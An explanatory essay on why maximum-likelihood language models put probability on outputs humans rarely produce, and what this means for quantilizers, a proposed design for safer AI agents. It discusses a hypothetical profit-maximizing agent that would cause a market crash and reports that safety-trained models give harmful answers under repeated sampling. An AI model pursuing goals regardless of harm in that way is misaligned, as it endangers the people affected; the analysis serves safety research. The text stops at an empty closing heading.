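# Rare outputs of maximum-likelihood imitators: truncation sampling and the quantilizer bound

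## What is an imitator's tail, and why would it matter for safety?

A maximum-likelihood imitator is a statistical model trained to give the highest possible probability to recorded human text or actions. The best-known examples are large language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. Such a model spreads probability over everything that could come next, including outputs that people rarely or never produce. Statisticians call the low-probability end of this spread its tail. The tail is a flaw to trim for someone who wants readable text, but it matters much more for the quantilizer, a proposed design for safer AI agents, because its safety guarantee depends on how much probability in the tail falls on disasters.

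### From a prefix to a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and its tokens average 4.79 characters on English web text (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Given some text so far (the prefix), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one using softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

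Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the prefix "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. (An exponential is never zero, so with a real vocabulary every token gets some probability, however absurd it would be as the next word.)

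To write something, a program draws one token at random from a hundred thousand or so, according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the prefix, runs the model again to get new probabilities (in the textbook's example, "the" now has .77), and draws again. It stops when it draws a special end token. Models that work this way are called autoregressive because each draw depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. If the tokens are replaced with moves in a game or commands to a computer, the same loop produces a sequence of actions.

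Greedy decoding avoids randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, and it is always the same for a given prefix. People prefer sampled text for most tasks, so a usable system normally keeps some randomness and can therefore sample from the tail.

The probabilities come from training on real documents. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty. This penalty, called log-loss or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gave "all" a probability of .44 and "that" a probability of .08, the penalty is about 1.2 bits when the next word is "all" and about 3.6 bits when it is "that". The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program then adjusts the model's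 weights to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next character of a text from the characters before it. Scheibner and colleagues remark that language-model training now essentially optimizes success at that guessing game.

The human distribution is the set of true probabilities with which the imitated people would produce each output in a given situation. The learned distribution is the set of probabilities that the trained model assigns before truncation. The average log-loss has a minimum set by how unpredictable the people are, and a model reaches it only if its learned distribution matches the human one. Training therefore pulls the learned distribution towards the human one, but we can observe only samples from the human distribution.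 The loss at each position also depends directly only on the probability of the token that occurred. The other tokens' probabilities affect it only because all the probabilities must sum to one, so training sets a hundred thousand small probabilities rather indirectly.

The chatbots most people use are no longer pure imitators. Jurafsky and Martin describe three training stages: pretraining on raw text, instruction tuning (still by log-loss, on examples of requests with suitable responses), and preference alignment, which uses reinforcement learning or a similar method to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. After the last stage, a model's probabilities are not estimates of what a person would write, so evidence about the tails of chatbots must be applied to imitators with some care.

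### Three different tails

"The tail" can mean at least three things in this area, and a fact about one of them often fails for the others.

The token tail is the set of many next tokens that each have very low probability at a single step, such as "carburettor" or "whom" after "So long and thanks for". In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed much of the poor quality of text sampled from the models of the time to this tail. They described an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of candidates that are each improbable but together get too much of the probability. For example, if 50,000 absurd tokens each have a one in ten million chance of being drawn at every step, together they have a 0.5% chance per step, and a passage of 200 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

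In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continues a mock news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Under plain sampling, it writes about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who reports that they say "Lunch, marge." A stray token also harms the text that follows, because it becomes part of the prefix and the model must then continue a text unlike anything a person wrote. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) distinguishes scoring from generating. A model that scores existing texts should give bad ones a little probability so that it can rank them too, but that probability serves no purpose when the model generates text. The usual remedy is truncation sampling, a family of rules (including top-k, nucleus and min-p) that set some next-token probabilities to zero before each draw.

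The sequence tail consists of whole texts, or whole series of actions, that are improbable compared with typical ones. The comparison matters because every long text is improbable in absolute terms, since the product of a few hundred numbers below one is tiny. If a model's log-loss is half a bit per character, which is lower than models achieve on most prose, an ordinary page of 3,000 characters has a probability of 2 to the power −1500, a decimal point followed by about 450 zeros. The page isn't strange; its probability is this low because the total is spread over an astronomical number of equally ordinary pages.

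Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, explain the point with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable result of many flips is all heads, yet hardly anyone would expect to see it. For 100 flips the numbers work out as follows:

| Result of 100 flips | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences |
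|---|---|---|
| All heads | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails, in one particular order | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| All tails | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 |

Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about eleven million times less likely than all heads, but there are so many such sequences that one of them comes up about 8% of the time. Nearly all the remaining probability is on sequences with a similar balance of heads and tails. We therefore compare a sequence's probability with the typical probability for its length, which here is around 10⁻³⁰. All tails is ten orders of magnitude less likely than that, so it lies in the sequence tail, even though no single flip in it was surprising. An everyday example is someone who drinks coffee most mornings and tea on the others, then drinks tea a hundred mornings in a row.

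Real text behaves similarly, at least at the high-probability end, where most of the evidence is. Meister and colleagues had people rate stories and news summaries written by humans and by models using several decoding methods. The human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the average log-probability of the model's own samples, while the badly rated texts were mostly *too* probable. In machine translation, the most probable output is often the empty string. The rating study provides little evidence about the sequence tail, because nearly all its decoding methods favour probable text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts were markedly less probable than average. Probability alone therefore doesn't show whether a text is good or odd, but texts far below the typical level may well be incoherent, as people generally find them.

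The behavioural tail consists of the kinds of action that the imitated people rarely or never take, however they word them. An example is a bookkeeper who receives an invoice for 400 euros and writes to the bank, "Please transfer the full balance of the account to this supplier today." The message is short and fluent, and its words are ordinary, but a bookkeeper would rarely send it in response to such an invoice.

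The probability of a kind of conduct is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would carry it out. Paying the 400 euros is close to certain because many thousands of wordings do it, even though any one polite email that does so is very unlikely. Emptying the account is rare because the probabilities of all its wordings add up to very little. Conduct can be rare even if none of its tokens is. A series of ten choices, each with a probability of one in four, has a probability of about one in a million.

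Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn the same idea into a measurement. Their "elicitation probability" is the chance that a response to a given query shows a specified behaviour. In tests with requests for dangerous chemicals, they sometimes measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. They warn that this may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in some form. Estimating that likelihood more directly requires sampling many responses and checking each one, which takes much more computation.

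Rare conduct is also easy to miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These models are not pure imitators and the requests were harmful, so the percentages don't measure how often an imitator of careful people would misbehave unprompted. They do show that a behaviour can be missing from a model's greedy answer and still have a probability above zero. The paper points out that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a model that receives a million queries a day will produce about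 one a day on average.

### An agent that relies on the tail

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. The idea is a response to a familiar worry about agents that maximize. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has the task of making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If a crash is the most profitable option, a maximizer will cause one.

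A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers trust to be mostly safe, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks those actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, for example the best tenth. Its behavior falls between a person's and a maximizer's. It seldom picks bizarre strategies, because people seldom choose them, and picking from the best tenth can make the expected harm at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

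Nobody knows how to write down a suitable base distribution by hand, and the obvious substitute is an imitator. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a model on what people do, describing the task to it, having it produce many human-like plans and keeping one of the best. Jermyn adds that one should be able to draw from the model many times without ever getting a bad output. Even a prompt that asks for the plan of a good person might, on an unlucky draw, produce the plan of someone who only believes themselves to be good.

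If a chatbot writes a garbled paragraph once in a thousand tries, the user can ask for another. Rare outputs matter more for a quantilizer, because its safety guarantee multiplies the frequency of catastrophic actions in the base distribution. Suppose people would take some disastrous action once in a billion decisions, and an imitator of those people gives it a probability of one in a million. The imitator's text could still read perfectly well, and its average log-loss would hardly change, but the guarantee would be a thousand times weaker than its designers thought. Jones and colleagues note that when the stakes are high, even a single failure can be catastrophic. Whether a learned distribution can serve as a trusted base therefore depends on probabilities far too small to notice in ordinary use, and on whether the rules that clean up text by cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens also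 reduce the tail of rare behaviours.

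## Why does maximum-likelihood training give probability to things humans would not produce?

Maximum-likelihood training gives extra probability to things humans would not produce because it always stops short of a perfect match to the human distribution, and log-loss penalizes some mismatches far more heavily than others. A model that matched the distribution exactly would give an absurd next token only as much probability as people do, which is usually almost none. Log-loss is lowest at that match, so extra probability in the tail does not lower it any further.

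### An uneven penalty

Write h(x) for the probability that people produce an output x, and m(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The average log-loss is −Σ h(x) ln m(x), which splits into two parts. One is the entropy of the human distribution, −Σ h(x) ln h(x), which measures how unpredictable people are and which no model can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the learned one:

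KL(human‖learned) = Σ h(x) ln [h(x) / m(x)]

This divergence, known as forward KL, is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Minimizing log-loss means minimizing forward KL. Swapping the two distributions gives reverse KL, Σ m(x) ln [m(x) / h(x)]. With natural logarithms, both are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Forward KL weights each term by h(x). If people sometimes produce x and the model gives it zero probability, the divergence is infinite because the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite. If people never produce x and the model gives it probability ε, the term for x is zero, and the divergence rises only because the real outputs lose that probability. If they lose it evenly, each one's probability is multiplied by 1 − ε and the divergence rises by −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small. Putting 1% of the probability on nonsense therefore adds about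 0.01 nats per choice. Reverse KL has the opposite bias, since it becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to something people never do, but rises very little if the model leaves out something they rarely do.

Suppose people choose between A, B and C, and C is rare.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
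| Model 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | infinite | 0.001 |

Model 1 has the best log-loss of the three even though it chooses C two hundred times too often. Its 0.22 nats come from the probability it takes away from A and B. Model 2 does badly because it almost never chooses B, which people choose half the time. Model 3 would pass for a human in any short test, but its log-loss becomes infinite the first time somebody chooses C. Forward KL is called mass-covering because it penalizes missing a real output far more than allowing a false one. Model 1's density ratio (its probability for an output divided by the human one) is 200 on C, which makes the model a bit strange if C is a harmless oddity but dangerous if C is emptying a client's bank account.

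Training would still change Model 1, though, because lowering C's score reduces the loss until C's probability reaches 0.001. So the uneven penalty explains which errors add little to the loss, but not why any errors remain.

### Finite data

If the training data contain 1,000 of these choices, there is a 37% chance that C never appears in them. A model that copied the observed frequencies would then give C zero probability, like Model 3, and incur an infinite penalty when C appeared in new text. The problem is much worse with real text, because almost every prefix longer than a few words is unique. The data contain only one continuation of it, and the model has to infer the other possibilities from similar prefixes. The data don't distinguish unseen tokens that are rare from those that are impossible, so a model can only get a low loss on new text by keeping some probability for all of them.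 Hewitt and colleagues call this hedging. They suggest that it may persist because developers often train on each document only once, so every update uses text the model has not seen before.

*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows how much extra spread this leaves. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a number slightly above one sharpens its distribution, and a number slightly below one flattens it. At the end of training, neither change can lower the loss. This implies that the entropy of the learned distribution, averaged over the training data, exactly equals the average log-loss. Since log-loss is human entropy plus forward KL, the model's entropy exceeds human entropy by exactly the forward KL, so on average imperfect learning makes the model too uncertain rather than overconfident.

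The equality strictly holds only once training has converged, and developers usually stop training large models earlier. Zucchet and Linderman still found that it held closely in the OLMo 2 and Pythia families of open models, where larger models had a lower loss and so a lower entropy. The proof covers only the data a model last trained on. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning by log-loss broke the equality on the original pretraining data, but the equality held on the fine-tuning data both before and after fine-tuning.

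Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to assign probability outside the range of real data. This goes slightly beyond the equality, which fixes the total extra spread but not how much of it is in the tail. For example, entropy also rises when a model treats a 70/30 choice between two sensible words as 50/50, which adds no probability to nonsense.

### Outputs that are never zero

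Softmax never returns an exact zero, but this matters less than it may seem, because a model can bring a token's probability down to about one in a billion by scoring it about 21 below a near-certain token.

Many tokens that people never use keep a small probability because training corrects large errors much faster than small ones. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the slope of forward KL with respect to one token's score is m(x) − h(x), the model's probability for the token minus the human probability. For a token that people never use, the downward push therefore equals the probability the token still has. The push is substantial at a probability of 1%, but at one in a million it is ten thousand times weaker and competes with much larger pushes from tokens that people do use.

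Hewitt and colleagues mention several proposals to replace softmax with functions that can return exact zeros. With ordinary log-loss, these functions bring back the problem of Model 3, because the loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one token that occurs in the data.

### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer causes another kind of error. A language model condenses the prefix into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, and its score is the dot product of the two lists. A hundred thousand scores therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, so the model can't set them independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gave this limit its name.

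*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) gives the example of a model with hidden size d = 1 and three tokens. All the distributions this model can produce lie on a single curve inside the triangle of possible distributions. If the human distribution is off the curve, training can do no better than the point on the curve with the lowest log-loss. More generally, a model's log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each prefix. This table has rank at most d + 1, meaning that at most d + 1 of its columns are linearly independent. If the table of human log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model must get the next-token distribution wrong after at least one prefix, by a theorem that *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates.

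Finlayson and colleagues also prove that if a model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than δ nats, it can't overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ). The other tokens keep at least a fraction e^(−δ) of their true total probability, so only the remainder can be wrongly assigned to that token. With δ = 0.05, the cap is just under 5 percentage points. This limit is useful for generating text but nearly useless for rare disasters, because it would allow a model to give a one-in-a-billion event a probability of about one in twenty.

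How much this bottleneck explains is in dispute, and Finlayson and colleagues think overestimation probably has many sources. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that d = 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary, so the geometric limit does little harm at the top of the distribution. They argue that the bottleneck does more damage during training, when corrections to all the scores pass back through the same narrow layer. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the correction loses between 95% and 99% of its magnitude there, and part of what gets through is random noise spread over the tail.

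Their simplest experiment uses an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol, so the true probability of a change of symbol is zero. A small transformer learned this rule when the language had 1,024 symbols. With 131,072 symbols, it did not learn the rule properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times in the data, and its samples jumbled different symbols together. This model had 106 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, and large models do learn to repeat a word. Still, the experiment shows that training can fail to find weights that give the right answer even when such weights exist.

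### The human distribution plus noise

Hewitt and colleagues put these causes into one simple formula. At each step, they treat the learned distribution as a mixture:

learned = λ × human + (1 − λ) × smoothing

The smoothing distribution is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and λ = 0.99, each token that people would never use gets a probability of about one in ten million, and together these tokens get nearly 1%.

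The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that every token's smoothing probability is fairly close to 1 divided by the vocabulary size. The second is that smoothing is a small part of the mixture, so λ stays above some constant such as 0.8. The third is that there is less smoothing where people are less predictable. Specifically, the probability of a token that people never use is at most α × e^(−H), where H is the human entropy at that step and α is a constant.

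The third assumption rests on the idea that models estimate high-entropy distributions better. Hewitt and colleagues call this idea probably the most tenuous, but they argue that the least predictable prefixes, such as a document that starts with "The", are also among the most common, so the model has seen a great many continuations. This argument works for "The" but is less convincing for an unusual prefix that could continue in hundreds of ways, since the data may contain only a few of those continuations.

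They illustrate the effect of smoothing with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training data. Without smoothing, the text is locally coherent, and their sample rambles plausibly about a flight controller for a quadcopter. When they mix in a uniform distribution, the text becomes incoherent once the model draws a word that never followed the previous four in the training data, and their sample ends in strings like "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth". After such a word, the model has no counts for the new context, so it draws the next word from the uniform distribution alone.

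The mixture describes the token tail well but can't fully explain the behavioural tail. Under the formula, a message that people would never write must include at least one draw from the smoothing part. That draw is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, so it almost always produces an obviously misplaced word. At each step, there is only about a one in ten million chance that it produces one particular word that fits the sentence and makes it wrong. Models write fluent falsehoods far more often than that, so some of their excess probability must have more structure than uniform noise.

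### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive one such structured excess in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider facts that follow no rule, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. In their setting, each training document contains at most one such fact and every fact in the data is true, so the training distribution gives falsehoods zero probability.

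Some facts that people will write down tomorrow are not in the training data. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of new statements with unseen facts is close to the share of training facts that occurred exactly once. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up about that share of real text. Such a model must give unseen statements roughly the right total probability. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that probability falls on false statements.

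Under the resulting bound, the rate of false statements is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and two correction terms. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) notes that the correction terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that occurs once, a calibrated model will make up the facts in about half of its own. The argument doesn't cover references to published papers, which usually appear many times, or arithmetic, which follows rules. Models make mistakes in both, but for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

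*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. By their bound, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

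The paper derives this from a more general argument. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model is calibrated, the error rate of its generated text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on a test made up of half valid statements and half random errors. Anything that makes valid and invalid statements hard to tell apart will therefore cause errors in generation too. One such cause is missing information, such as an unknown birthday, and another is a model too simple to capture the pattern. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two, so an earlier "she" or "he" can't affect whether it continues "completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". On a pair of sentences that differ only in that earlier pronoun, it is wrong at least half the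 time.

The argument needs only a weak form of calibration, which minimizing log-loss provides. If the statements above the threshold had too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will learn to do so. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes anything up, but it would predict human text very poorly.

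Whether these bounds apply to conduct depends on whether the conduct follows a common pattern or requires a rare fact. The data contain a great many examples of bookkeepers not spending an account's whole balance on a 400-euro invoice. This regularity is more like arithmetic than like birthdays, so the bounds don't force an imitator of bookkeepers to get it wrong. But the supplier's account number may appear in the data once or not at all. An imitator that can't look it up could well write an otherwise flawless instruction to pay the right amount to an account that doesn't exist.

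### Is the mass-covering story right?

Some researchers think the usual contrast between forward and reverse KL is misleading for language models. Their evidence comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Researchers can compute both divergences here because they can read the teacher's probabilities directly.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the student is a softmax over tokens, the gradients of forward and reverse KL vanish only where student and teacher agree on every token. *SelecTKD* (2025) gives a similar proof. In Wu and colleagues' toy experiments, both divergences reached the teacher's distribution after 200 or more passes over the data. They point out that the textbook example differs because it fits a single bell curve to data with several peaks, so forward KL stretches the curve over all the peaks and reverse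 KL settles on one. Before the student matched the teacher, they found roughly the reverse of what that example suggests about the tail, with forward KL fitting the likely tokens first and reverse KL fitting the unlikely ones first. The gradients explain this order. If a token has a true probability of one in a billion and the student gives it one in a million, reverse KL pushes its score down about seven times harder than forward KL does.

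The proof assumes that training can move every score independently. In a real model, all prefixes share weights, so correcting the scores for one prefix changes the scores for others. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the equivalence requires a student with enough capacity and an exact optimum, and that distillation rarely has either. Zucchet and Linderman tested this with a small model in which all prefixes share weights. With few prefixes to learn, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same entropy. With more, forward KL pushed the student's entropy above the teacher's and reverse KL pushed it below. When the task became hard enough, both raised it.

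Wu and colleagues are right about the optimum, and the mass-covering explanation applies to models that fall short of it. With unlimited data and capacity, a maximum-likelihood imitator would have the same tail as humans, including whatever disasters people cause, with no excess. Real imitators have limited data and capacity, so the direction of the divergence still matters for them, although the gap between their distribution and the human one should shrink as models improve.

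### Changing the loss

If log-loss is part of the cause, one remedy is to keep it but stop training on the examples where it is highest, as Kang and Hashimoto (2020) do in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. In a sample of 300 headlines from their news dataset, 35% contained facts that were not in the article text given to the model, such as the word "Thursday". A model can only learn to write such facts by learning to invent them. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. The method first trains on all the examples, then keeps a running estimate of the losses and skips the fraction with the highest loss, 60% in this case.

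They scored the results with HUSE, a measure that reaches 1 when a classifier with access to human ratings can't tell a model's text from people's. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.58, with its quality component rising from 0.58 to 0.70 and its diversity component falling from 0.98 to 0.88. The method's weakness is that rare examples have high loss as well as wrong ones. When Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) tried it on story writing, it discarded the long stories, and the trained model wrote texts that were too short, and less varied than those from plain log-loss training.

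In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji and colleagues propose a different loss, based on half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This distance cannot exceed 1, and it is only 0.001 for Model 3 in the example above, whose forward KL is infinite. Computing it requires the human probabilities, which nobody has, so their method (TaiLr) approximates it by giving less weight to training tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The parameter γ controls the size of the reduction. At γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 keeps about 91% of its weight, and one with a probability of 0.001 keeps about 1%.

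One test of TaiLr used artificial text from a model whose probabilities were known exactly. On held-out text, the TaiLr model and the log-loss model differed in log-loss by about 0.01 nats. Under the known model, TaiLr's samples scored 0.16 nats better than the log-loss model's. These results illustrate how little log-loss reveals about what a model will write.

TaiLr loses some of the signal from real but rare choices because it can't distinguish them from noise. It also needs tuning, since the best γ was about 0.1 for translation but about 0.00001 for stories. At the story setting, only tokens with a probability of around one in 100,000 or less lose at least half their weight, so the method is close to ordinary log-loss except in the far tail.

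Reverse KL is appealing for reducing false outputs because it penalizes a model for giving probability to outputs that people would be unlikely to produce. Computing it requires the human probability of each output the model produces, but human data consist only of samples. In practice, a teacher model can supply the probabilities instead, but the student then inherits any errors in the tail of the teacher's distribution.

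Reverse KL also reduces variety. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with Qwen3 models, reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, whether the training text came from the teacher or the student. In self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information, reverse KL made the entropy collapse. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* adds that the reverse KL loss can stay low while the student matches the teacher poorly on everything but the main tokens.

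Recent comparisons don't clearly show which gives better text either. Wu and colleagues found only small differences between forward and reverse KL, and did better with a weighted mixture. Jung, Yoon and colleagues also treat them as complementary in *ToDi*, because forward KL raises the probability of tokens that the student underestimates and reverse KL lowers the probability of those it overestimates. Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* that reverse KL does better with the teacher's ordinary probabilities, but forward KL consistently does better when a higher temperature flattens them. The temperature is a number that divides the scores before softmax.

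All of these studies judge the losses mainly by the text the models generate, but a quantilizer needs a base distribution that keeps disasters very unlikely. If an imitator raises the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million, the error adds about one millionth of a nat to forward KL, six millionths of a nat to reverse KL, and one millionth to total variation. Reverse KL is the most sensitive of the three, but even its change would be too small to detect in the ordinary noise of a training run.

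## How accurate are the learned tails when they can be checked?

When researchers know the true probabilities, they find that imitators give too little probability to rare but well-formed outputs and too much to malformed ones. This evidence comes from small models trained on artificial languages. Tests on larger models and on human choices are less direct, and none measures how often an imitator would do something disastrous.

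### Why human text gives no answer key

A model's probability for a sentence can't be checked against the true probability, because nobody knows the true one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that corpus frequencies can't stand in for it, because they give zero probability to every sentence that isn't in the corpus. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, illustrate the problem by comparing a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke with a string of half-words. Probably nobody had ever written either, so corpus frequencies would give both zero probability, yet any English speaker would call the first far more likely.

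Developers usually report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average log-loss per token. An average can hide large errors on rare items. Suppose one test sentence in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and the model gives each of these a millionth of its true probability. If sentences average 20 tokens, the error raises a perplexity of 20 to about 20.01.

Psychologists can measure some human probabilities with the cloze task, in which many people each supply the next word of a sentence. The results are coarse, since with 100 participants the smallest frequency above zero is 1%. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, give this low resolution as one reason why model probabilities predict people's reading effort better than cloze data do. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) compared GPT-2,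 RoBERTa and Pythia with cloze answers and found that most models underestimated the probability of the human answers by several orders of magnitude. The comparison itself may explain part of the gap, because completing a sentence for a psychologist differs from writing a web page, and because a word with a true probability of 0.1% is measured at 1% if one of 100 participants happens to choose it.

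More participants would help only down to a point, because a sample of n outputs reveals very little about probabilities far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that sampling can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, and this limit applies equally to people and models.

### An artificial language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues got around the problem by substituting a model for the human population. They trained GPT2-medium (about 350 million parameters) from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from a collection of web pages. They treated its output as a language, sampling at a temperature of 0.85 to bring the entropy closer to that of natural text. The sentences are passable at best (one mentions a woman and "her husband, elizabeth bailey"), but their probabilities can be computed exactly.

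LeBrun and colleagues then trained new models on samples alone from this language. In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2 models and an LSTM, an older type of network, on a million sentences and tested them on 500,000 new ones. The error for a sentence is the logarithm of the density ratio, which is the model's probability divided by the true probability. An error of −2.3 means that the model gives the sentence a tenth of its true probability.

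Most of the errors were negative, and they grew as the sentences became rarer. Any imperfect model underestimates on average, because the error averaged over samples from the language is minus the forward KL. The growth with rarity is more informative, because small errors adding up over more tokens do not fully explain it. Rare sentences tend to be long, but the errors on long sentences were larger than the average error per token multiplied by the length.

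When the researchers trained models on 30 million sentences, in 60 rounds of 500,000 fresh sentences each, the underestimation shrank at first and then levelled off over most of the distribution. In a separate run, they trained GPT2-medium repeatedly on the same million sentences. By about the fifth pass, its probabilities for both the common and the rare sentences in that set were almost exactly right, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences.

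Since probabilities must sum to one, the missing probability had to be on other sequences, and the models weren't overestimating the common sentences. To find it, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens, up to 30 times each, producing 15 million damaged sequences. The model's estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more. Even among sequences that were equally improbable in the artificial language, the model underestimated the intact ones and overestimated the damaged ones. It also overestimated strings of tokens drawn entirely at random.

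They repeated the first experiment with four versions of the language, at temperatures of 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15. The models did worst on the most predictable version and best on the least predictable. This fits the assumption in Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing model that estimates are better where entropy is high, although the experiment compares whole languages, not single steps. The result is also slightly worrying for safety, because careful professionals, such as a bookkeeper who nearly always pays the invoice in front of them, are predictable and so closer to the low-entropy case.

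It is unclear how far these results carry over to real language, because LeBrun and colleagues don't know how much their artificial language differs in structure from a natural one. They think it is probably less structured, which they expect makes it easier to learn, if anything. The learners also had the advantage of the same architecture as the model that generated the language. The underestimation also appeared when they fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 models on the artificial sentences.

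The scale is a bigger limitation. Thirty million sentences is probably less than a billion words, while developers now train on trillions. The experiment concerns the sequence tail, and the damaged sequences it tested were garbled. It shows that the ratio of learned to true probability is too high for garbled text, but it doesn't measure how much probability such text receives in total. It also didn't test fluent but harmful text, such as the email that empties a client's account.

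### Missing good rarities and inventing bad ones

If a model underestimates rare but sensible outputs, it is duller than the people it imitates. A quantilizer built on it has fewer clever plans to choose from, so it does its job less well, but its guarantee mostly holds. If the model instead overestimates bad outputs, the expected harm of the base distribution rises, which weakens the guarantee.

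This division has exceptions, because some rare human actions are precautions. Perhaps one bookkeeper in two hundred would phone a supplier whose bank details had changed unexpectedly, and an imitator that never makes the call is less safe. But the main danger is invention, and a test set of human text is badly suited to revealing it because the worst inventions are rare or absent there. The ratio of the model's probability to the human probability averages at most 1 over human outputs, because the model's probabilities sum to 1. So at most one human output in a thousand can be one that the model overestimates a thousandfold.

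### Do larger models do better?

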